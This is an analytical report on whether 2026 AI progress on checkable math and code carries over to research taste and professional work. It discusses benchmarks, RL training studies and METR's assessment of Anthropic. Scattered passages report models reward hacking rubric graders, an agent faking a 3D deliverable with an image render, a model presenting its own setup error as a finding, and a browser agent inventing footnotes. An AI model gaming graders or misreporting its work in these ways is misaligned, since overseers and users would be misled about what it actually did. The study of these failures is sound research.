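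*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with one researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark therefore keeps only 92 pairs of proposals, for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher out of five. The team estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

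The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leaders on general agentic tests, which fits Greenblatt's claim. But each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models or measure how fast they are improving.

Some of the errors also look more like a bad habit than a lack of taste. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the instructions told models not to focus on how well it did so. Baig and colleagues found that models focused on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question, as they did in 18 pairs. Removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the researchers' score.

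In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight models to choose between two next directions for a project, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction in both presentation orders on 45% to 67.5% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. Always choosing the direction whose wording was more similar to the project's would have scored 80%. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and the amount of disagreement among people would make that hard to justify.

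Choosing between two options is also easier than thinking of one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how many ideas in 2026 papers the proposals had anticipated. The models' proposals matched the human papers at about 18% of the level at which those papers matched one another. The proposals shared the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their methods, although two human papers rarely share a method either.

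Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas that people went on to pursue, but human reviewers gave it the worst ratings. The ratings are more informative, because an idea can match what people went on to do without being good. Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without being told their source. The models scored close to people on presentation (58 against 63 out of 100) but far lower on expected success (50 against 71). However, the reviewers labeled 86% of the models' proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores, and most of the six models were small or cheap.

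### One replication task, 12 models

Low scores can hide improvement. In the replication test with 12 OpenAI models, the number of requirements each attempt met, out of 14, rose steadily from model to model, but a pass-or-fail verdict would have shown no gains until GPT-5. The task was to rebuild an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate as a way to supervise AI. In the experiment, a small network, the judge, learns to recognize handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each plans its moves by searching through possible continuations.

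GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier, but its attempts failed in other ways, such as having the players move at random. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hard parts. o1 built a real search and debate in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the lying player cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models worked, including all three by GPT-5.6.

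Arithmetic shows why the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

A researcher who only asks whether a model's experiment is usable might therefore see no progress for years and then a rapid change. But the test's author chose the task after models had learned to do it. On other tasks, partial scores may have risen for a while and then stopped, and we can't tell from a steady rise alone which kind of task we are looking at.

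The author also concludes that a task may look impossible to verify only because models are too weak to produce anything worth grading. That is true of this task, but it always had a right answer that a competent programmer could have checked. The obstacle was a lack of successes for RL to reinforce.

Taste is hard to grade for a different reason, which is that experts disagree even about attempts that are easy to read. In Baig and colleagues' data, experts agreed more when the gap in quality was larger. If models stop writing obviously bad proposals, the remaining differences will be smaller and grading could get harder, the opposite of what happened with the replication task.

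The replication task is also mostly code, and the original researchers had already chosen the question and designed the test, so a model could succeed with almost no research taste. The result is good evidence about how to measure progress, but it only very weakly supports the claim that research taste is improving.

### Training on forecasts

Forecasting may be the easiest kind of judgment to reward, because events eventually settle each question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual measure, the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

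(o − p)²

averaged over all questions. This is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting what it really believes. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for one of 100%.

The standard RL algorithm breaks this property when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains two forecasts for that same event, 60% and 80%. They have the same expected penalty because they are equally far from the true probability. But with only two forecasts, the division gives the better-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training would keep pushing the model towards 100%. Without the division, both forecasts have an average advantage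 of zero.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a version of the algorithm without that division. It compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, on news questions that resolved after 7 to 90 days. Most of the trained copies beat the original. The copies trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score each did best on their own score, and the logarithmic copy also had the most accurate confidence levels.

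Other teams have extended the method. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards a model for forecasts on several dates before a question resolves. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) covers questions where the model has to supply its own answer and a confidence p. A correct answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one −1 − p², so the model's expected score is highest when it gives its most likely answer and states its true confidence. Xu et al. (2026) report in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model with 14 billion weights matched the accuracy of larger frontier models after such training. But they note that one model trained on tens of thousands of questions from the news had not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money.

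So domain expansion works for forecasting, at least over a few months. Forecasting is still quite different from research taste, because someone else supplies the question and the model's answer doesn't affect what happens. Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to research taste.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results. The training pairs all came from natural language processing. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the higher-scoring idea in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

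| Model | Language processing | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| SFT on the answers alone | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| SFT on some reasoning, then RL | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, no special training | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The trained models led GPT-5 by 10 to 16 points in the field they trained on and by at most three points elsewhere, much as Greenblatt would expect. They still improved a lot on their starting point in other fields, but part of that gain came from giving the same answer when the order was reversed.

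RL also taught the models less reasoning than their accuracy suggests. In one run, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and still earned the reward. In the run shown in the table, the model increasingly gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", even though neither description had a date.

### Training on how papers were received

Scientific communities leave large records of what they valued, such as citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to build 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models with RL to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They also trained separate copies on computer science alone, which directly tests Greenblatt's claim about transfer. The table gives the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

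| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Math | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

In other fields, training on computer science alone produced between a third and a little over half of the gain from training on all fields. That is more transfer than Greenblatt's account suggests, though predicting citations in physics is very similar to predicting them in computer science. Accuracy also rose on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and on pairs of papers ranked by peer-review scores instead of citations.

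GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the same test without special training. This seems to contradict *TastyBench*, probably because the two tests differ. Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers with large differences in citations and showed models the abstracts, which often include the results. *TastyBench* removed the results and compared papers within one narrow area. A model can do well on Tong and colleagues' easier test by recognizing popular topics.

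Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge as the reward in training a model to propose ideas. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but three leading models rated the new ones better than the original model's for 81.5% of starting papers. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations.

Gong and colleagues object that citations arrive years after the decision and depend on prestige and networks. They used journal placement instead, and stripped the methods and results from each paper, leaving only the question and its theoretical framing. In management, a model with 4 billion weights assigned 59.2% of ideas to the correct tier out of four after supervised fine-tuning. A majority vote of the editors got 41.6%, and 11 frontier models averaged 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.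 The comparison favors the trained model because it had seen 4,479 labeled examples of a task that was new to the editors.

RL with a chain of thought reached only 40.3% on the same task. SFT also beat RL on Mule and colleagues' main test, so RL may not be the best way to teach this kind of verdict. Across eight social sciences, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with longer reasoning and 32.3% without it. But in Baig and colleagues' test, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, so the benefit seems to depend on the model or the task.

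### Training on research plans

Designing a study may suit RL better. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of several thousand published papers. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The grader could see the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. It gave credit for an item only if that part of the plan met the item and avoided general faults such as vagueness.

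Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans that the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training, and preferred the new ones 70% of the time. They judged the new plans sounder and more likely to produce good results, but less feasible and slightly less clear to carry out. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. After about 120 training steps, the model's own grades kept rising while those of a stronger judge stopped keeping up. Other rubric training has shown the same pattern of reward hacking. The team used the version from step 100.

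In this experiment, SFT on reference plans made a smaller model worse. The model satisfied 12.0% of rubric items initially, 3.4% after SFT and up to 29.7% after RL. The reference plans were vague summaries, which may partly explain why these results differ from those on judging papers.

The gains also carried over between fields. A model trained on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. On the preprint goals, it beat the model trained on such preprints. This is the best evidence against Greenblatt's view that taste transfers poorly, but language models did the grading outside machine learning, and the grading used the same general guidelines in every field. Learning to write specific, complete plans would therefore raise a model's scores in every field, even if it understood medicine or physics no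 better.

The prompts also supplied the goals, so the model practiced designing studies but not deciding whether they were worth doing. Goel and colleagues think the training mainly drew out planning abilities the model already had, which would limit the gains from more training of the same kind.

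## What the record of frontier models shows

The forecasts are about frontier models, but developers don't publish their training mix. As with Deep Research, when a new model gets better at work outside math and code, outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from transfer or from direct training on that work. Better pretraining or more computation at answer time could also explain it. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its September 2026 model to years of research on pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

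The software around a model can also greatly change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that works the same way for every developer's models. Buntz (2026) reported in *R&D World* that its score was almost perfect with a custom adapter. Anyone who compared the higher score with an older model's standard score would mistake the adapter's effect for something the model had learned.

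Slow progress outside math and code is also hard to interpret, because developers may not be trying to improve models there. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs with a median of around $70,000. Software engineers therefore earn about nine times as much in total as writers, which gives developers a strong reason to work on code first. But lack of effort is a poor explanation for weak transfer, because strong transfer would improve writing without anyone working on it.

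### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of whether progress had accelerated used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of math benchmarks;
- an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and tested how well each curve predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The analysis puts the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so this faster improvement means the time horizon doubled in a third to a half of the time it had taken before. Several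 curves that bend upward also predicted well, so the data don't determine the exact rate.

Comparing the two kinds of model doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Within the same few months, developers increased RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. Any of these changes could have raised the scores.

Progress on WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its whole record best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their RL on such restricted conditions. If that is right, gains from RL on code would have failed to carry over even to another kind of coding that a program can score. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect.

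The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and math, where developers have tried hardest and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Its analysis is good evidence that progress changed when reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show that progress in law or management changed too.

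### Whether easy checking predicts success on METR's tasks

If models owe their strengths to automatic checking, they should do unusually well on the tasks that are easiest to check. A 2026 analysis tested this on the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. GPT-5.4 was placed inside each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 features. Most of these were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether known methods were enough, and whether the task resembled those that developers probably train on.

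Longer tasks are usually harder for models, so the author compared each model's success rate with the rate that its time-horizon curve predicts for a task of that length:

residual = (actual success rate) − (predicted success rate)

Suppose the curve predicts a 50% success rate on a task that takes a person two hours, and the model succeeds 80% of the time. The residual is +30 points, so the task is easier for the model than its length suggests. The author averaged the residuals of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI and looked for task features that went with high residuals.

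The features had almost no link with success. The three named in advance as the most promising all had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. One of these three features described work that takes little effort to check and needs no new ideas, much like the category of software task on which Greenblatt expects very long time horizons. Among the other features, only the sufficiency of known methods was clearly linked with success, and then barely, on one of three statistical measures.

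The author calls this mostly a null result but still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others. METR's suite consists of software tasks that a program can grade, so even its hardest-to-check tasks are easy to check compared with a legal brief. That narrow range would make an effect hard to detect. The ratings may also be wrong, since the author checked only some of them by hand. Cheating is another problem, because a model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have done honestly.

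So the analysis doesn't contradict Greenblatt, who mainly compares checkable software tasks with other work. But it suggests that ease of checking alone explains little about which software tasks are hard for models. The author guesses that models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can keep making small, measurable improvements.

### Very hard mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally hard math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

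OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. It solved a quarter of the unseen problems but only about a tenth of the others, so access didn't visibly help. Unless the revision greatly changed the split, access also couldn't explain a score near 98%, because knowing all 28 solutions would bring a model only to 58%.

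Premise 2 of the runway argument has therefore held up extremely well on checkable math, where more training of this kind kept making models better at the kind of task they were trained on. But even software engineering doesn't move in step with math. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a record 170 on the math version of Epoch AI's index but 164 on the software version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These differences are modest on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but each company's model leads in a different subject.

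### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to test AI on tasks much closer to paid work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and include 3D models, architectural plans, videos, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

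| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 21%. In a little over a year, the number of acceptable projects from the best agent rose from about 6 to about 99.

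At the start, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the test setup improved between the first two rows of the table. Agents got a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same software as Fable 5 but a smaller budget, so the model probably made a large difference too.

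This is the best evidence that progress has reached well beyond math and code. People judge the results, and all but ten of the projects are private, so developers can't train on the private ones. But they can train on similar projects, and they have had a reason to since the index became well known. Coding skill may also help directly, because an agent can build many 3D models and animations by writing scripts.

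These scores can't separate transfer from domain expansion, as the earlier toy formula shows. FrontierMath scores rose by 92.6 points and the automation rate by 38.8, or 0.42 times as much. If developers trained on none of the freelance work, a transfer ratio of 0.42 would produce that result. If they trained on some of it and gained as much there as in math, a lower ratio would produce the same result: about 0.17 if they trained on 30% of the work, or zero if they trained on 42%. Points on two such different tests aren't really comparable, so 0.42 is only an illustration, but a more accurate figure would be just as ambiguous.

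The projects also show a limit of forecasts that extend METR's time horizon. In software, models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall with project length. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't use a trend in software, such as progress from one-day to one-month tasks, to predict when AI will do a month of architectural work.

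### An automatic judge for freelance work

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the agent so that its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human evaluators' rate, then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
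|---|---|---|
| Older systems, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this happened. Its image of a redesigned bathroom looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and using such programs is one of current agents' weakest skills.

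That matters for extending training to new domains, because developers who want to train on design work need a grader that can run thousands of times, and training with this judge would reward fake renders. The judge may have been accurate on older models only because their work was too poor to fool it. If so, developers would have to keep improving the judge as the model improved, as with rubric rewards.

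### Code that maintainers would accept

Cognition's FrontierCode covers only programming, but it grades code on maintainers' criteria as well as tests. According to Epoch AI, the criteria in version 1.1 include whether a change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. Cognition launched version 2.0 in October 2026, and Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's November comparison.

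That can't be compared with scores on the original version. But The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives two models' results on both the original version and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses automatic tests for grading, so their results on the two benchmarks can be usefully compared.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Original FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
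| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |

Some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks, since Cognition built FrontierCode to be hard and reports separate scores for its most difficult subsets. Still, the low scores are consistent with METR's finding that maintainers would reject much of the code that passes tests. The newer model more than doubled the older one's score on FrontierCode while gaining 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro. In at least this case, the qualities that ordinary tests miss were improving fast, whether through transfer or because Anthropic trained for them.

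### Other professional work

Results outside math and code vary too much for a single number to summarize. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. The same model completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are cleaner and more self-contained, while the freelance projects often require several kinds of files that must be consistent with one another.

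Models also fail many tasks whose results can be checked. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, from 55 branches of industry. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9% of them but had an average score of 77.4%, so it evidently did much of the work correctly on many of the tasks it failed.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI three such tasks, and it failed all of them. Claude Code's rebuilt version of an interactive economic model looked good but gave wrong predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small faults that, even after about 40 comments, Ho would rather have started again. A browser agent copied an article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of becoming the better writer of such articles by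 the end of 2026.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test, which graded six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these newer models didn't meet the employee standard either, although they led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

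The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Interpreting results correctly is part of research taste, so this mistake is consistent with the weak results on *TastyBench*. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to copy, while a staff designer made a simple one.

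These are a few tasks from a single employer, and colleagues of the people who normally do the work set the standard. The average may also understate progress because it excludes a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

### Leech's and Karpathy's readings

Leech thinks the record is uneven because developers keep training models on more tasks, but the models still don't generalize far beyond them. Leech's main example from 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, apparently a major test of how far RL on checkable tasks could go. It did very well on benchmarks, but Leech considered it the most uneven of all the models. On this view, the Remote Labor Index rose because developers trained models on more kinds of work, and it will keep rising only as long as they keep adding more.

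Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a similar view in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) but allows for some transfer to closely related domains. He thinks abilities "spike" near domains where a program can check the answers. He attributes most of the progress in 2025 to much longer RL runs on models of about the same size. These runs produced models that could be brilliant in one area and as confused as a struggling schoolchild in another.

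Karpathy also explains why benchmarks might hide this. A benchmark needs a way to score answers, so developers can usually build a similar training environment. Even if they never train on the test itself, training on problems close to it will raise the score without much improvement elsewhere. Karpathy therefore stopped trusting benchmarks in 2025 and wondered what it would look like for AI to beat all of them without becoming generally intelligent.

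The results on FrontierMath and the Epoch AI work tasks together fit that worry fairly well, because the models that nearly finished FrontierMath still fell short on the work tasks. The best evidence against it is the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose more than sixteenfold even though private projects, human evaluators and a wide range of file types make the benchmark hard to target with this kind of training. But developers had a year in which they could have built freelance-style environments, and outsiders can't check whether they did without their training records.

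Games may be another counterexample. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is neither math nor code, and it rewards planning many steps ahead. But a program can check whether a run was won, so the game would be a convenient training environment.

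Models have also improved where they were weakest. Mollick (2026) had early access to Fable 5.2 and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, and Mollick found the remaining gaps harder to describe as a result. This is one user's impression, but it is quite a change from the confused schoolchild Karpathy described 11 months earlier.

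Computer use may be the best-measured case of a weak area improving as fast as a strong one. In February 2026 Epoch AI cited METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A five-hour horizon in software could therefore correspond to three minutes in computer use. Both horizons were doubling roughly twice a year. At that rate, computer use was about three years behind software, with a 40-fold gap equal to about 2.7 years and a 100-fold gap to about 3.3. However, developers were also training agents directly for computer use.

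## Whether progress on easy-to-verify tasks could be enough

AI could get much better at hard-to-verify work even if transfer is weak and nobody can yet grade a legal brief reliably. AI research takes place on computers, and much of it is programming. If AI does the programming much faster, researchers may sooner discover training methods that work for everything else. This argument has three premises:

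1. RL will keep making AI better at easy-to-verify work.
2. AI that is very good at easy-to-verify work will greatly speed up AI research.
3. Faster research will find ways to make AI good at hard-to-verify work.

The argument doesn't require AI to replace researchers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

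The first premise has good support from the FrontierMath results. The other two are more doubtful.

### Which parts of AI research are cheap to check

In the Redwood Research post on easy-to-verify software tasks, Greenblatt goes through the work of an AI company and asks how much of it a model could easily check itself.

| Work | Cheap to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes | Small runs can be compared with a slower version known to be correct |
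| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests can show whether they work |
| Trying out prompts and the software around a model | Often | A good, cheap benchmark gives a score |
| Building RL environments | Unclear | Flaws are hard to spot, and it isn't clear how many flawed environments training can tolerate |
| Speeding up full-scale training runs | No | Checking takes expensive experiments, and some changes also affect what the model learns |
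| Choosing ideas, setting up experiments and reading the results | No | This takes research taste |

Greenblatt thinks little current AI research belongs in the top rows. Very high performance on that work alone should therefore speed up research moderately, and companies would then quickly hit a bottleneck elsewhere. Greenblatt isn't very confident about this and adds that companies may find ways to make more of their research checkable.

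A task being easy to check doesn't guarantee that a model will do it well. In Greenblatt's trial on a checkable AI research task, the model spent most of its time on small adjustments and a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

### Why a partial speed-up runs into a limit

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how the slow part of a job limits the whole. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

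1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose AI does 40% of research work ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 60 days for the unchanged part and 4 for the rest, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers then spend 94% of their time on the part AI doesn't help with, so making AI even faster would speed up research very little.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
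|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

These shares are illustrations, and Greenblatt doesn't give a figure. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they have good reason to change it once part of the work takes little effort.

### Human taste and AI labor

One reply to Greenblatt's bottleneck is that people can supply the taste while AI supplies the labor. Under Amdahl's law, how much the human part limits the speedup depends on its share of the time, however important it is, and judgment may take little time. If a 20-day project needs two days of human judgment and 18 days of labor, and AI does the labor ten times as fast, the project takes under four days.

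Greenblatt finds this fairly plausible. As far as Greenblatt knows, a lot of current progress comes from relatively uninteresting research that doesn't depend much on clever ideas. A company would therefore gain a lot from engineers with mediocre taste who worked very fast, and AI with moderately better taste than today's might resemble them. People would still provide ideas and some direction, but AI could do months of work on a project by itself.

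The weak point is that some of those 18 days aren't spent on labor. A model can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the speed of the chips still limits how quickly the run finishes.

### Cheap experiments instead of judgment

A second reply is that a model with poor taste can compensate by trying more ideas. Suppose 20% of an experienced researcher's ideas work, compared with 2% of an AI's. The researcher needs five tests on average to find a good idea, and the AI needs 50. The AI's poor taste then adds $450 to the cost of a good idea if each test costs $10, a negligible amount for an AI company, but $45 million if each test costs $1 million.

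Tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas from the researcher, 200 good ones and 40 bad ones pass, so 83% of the apparent successes are real. Of 1,000 ideas from the AI, 20 good ones and 49 bad ones pass, so only 29% are real. Repeating a cheap test would remove most of the bad ideas that passed by chance, but not those that work in a small model and fail in a large one. Someone would still have to choose which ideas deserve an expensive run.

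Greenblatt thinks AI research would accelerate massively if AI could do easy-to-verify tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, even if it were no better than current models at anything else. This might happen through discoveries from tiny experiments. In more realistic cases, the need for expensive experiments would limit progress. To use those experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers, AI would need research taste at least as good as theirs. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

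Training this skill directly is difficult because developers generally don't have enough compute for RL in which each attempt uses as much as a real research project. They would have to train on smaller projects and hope that the skill carried over to larger ones. Greenblatt thinks that might not be very hard. But the argument still depends on a kind of transfer, from small projects to large ones instead of from math to law.

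### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

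The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

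METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective estimate, however, and according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

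The interviews partly support the idea of combining human taste with AI labor. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

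Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is unfortunate because Greenblatt's prediction is about a bottleneck. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

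### How much faster researchers must be working

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

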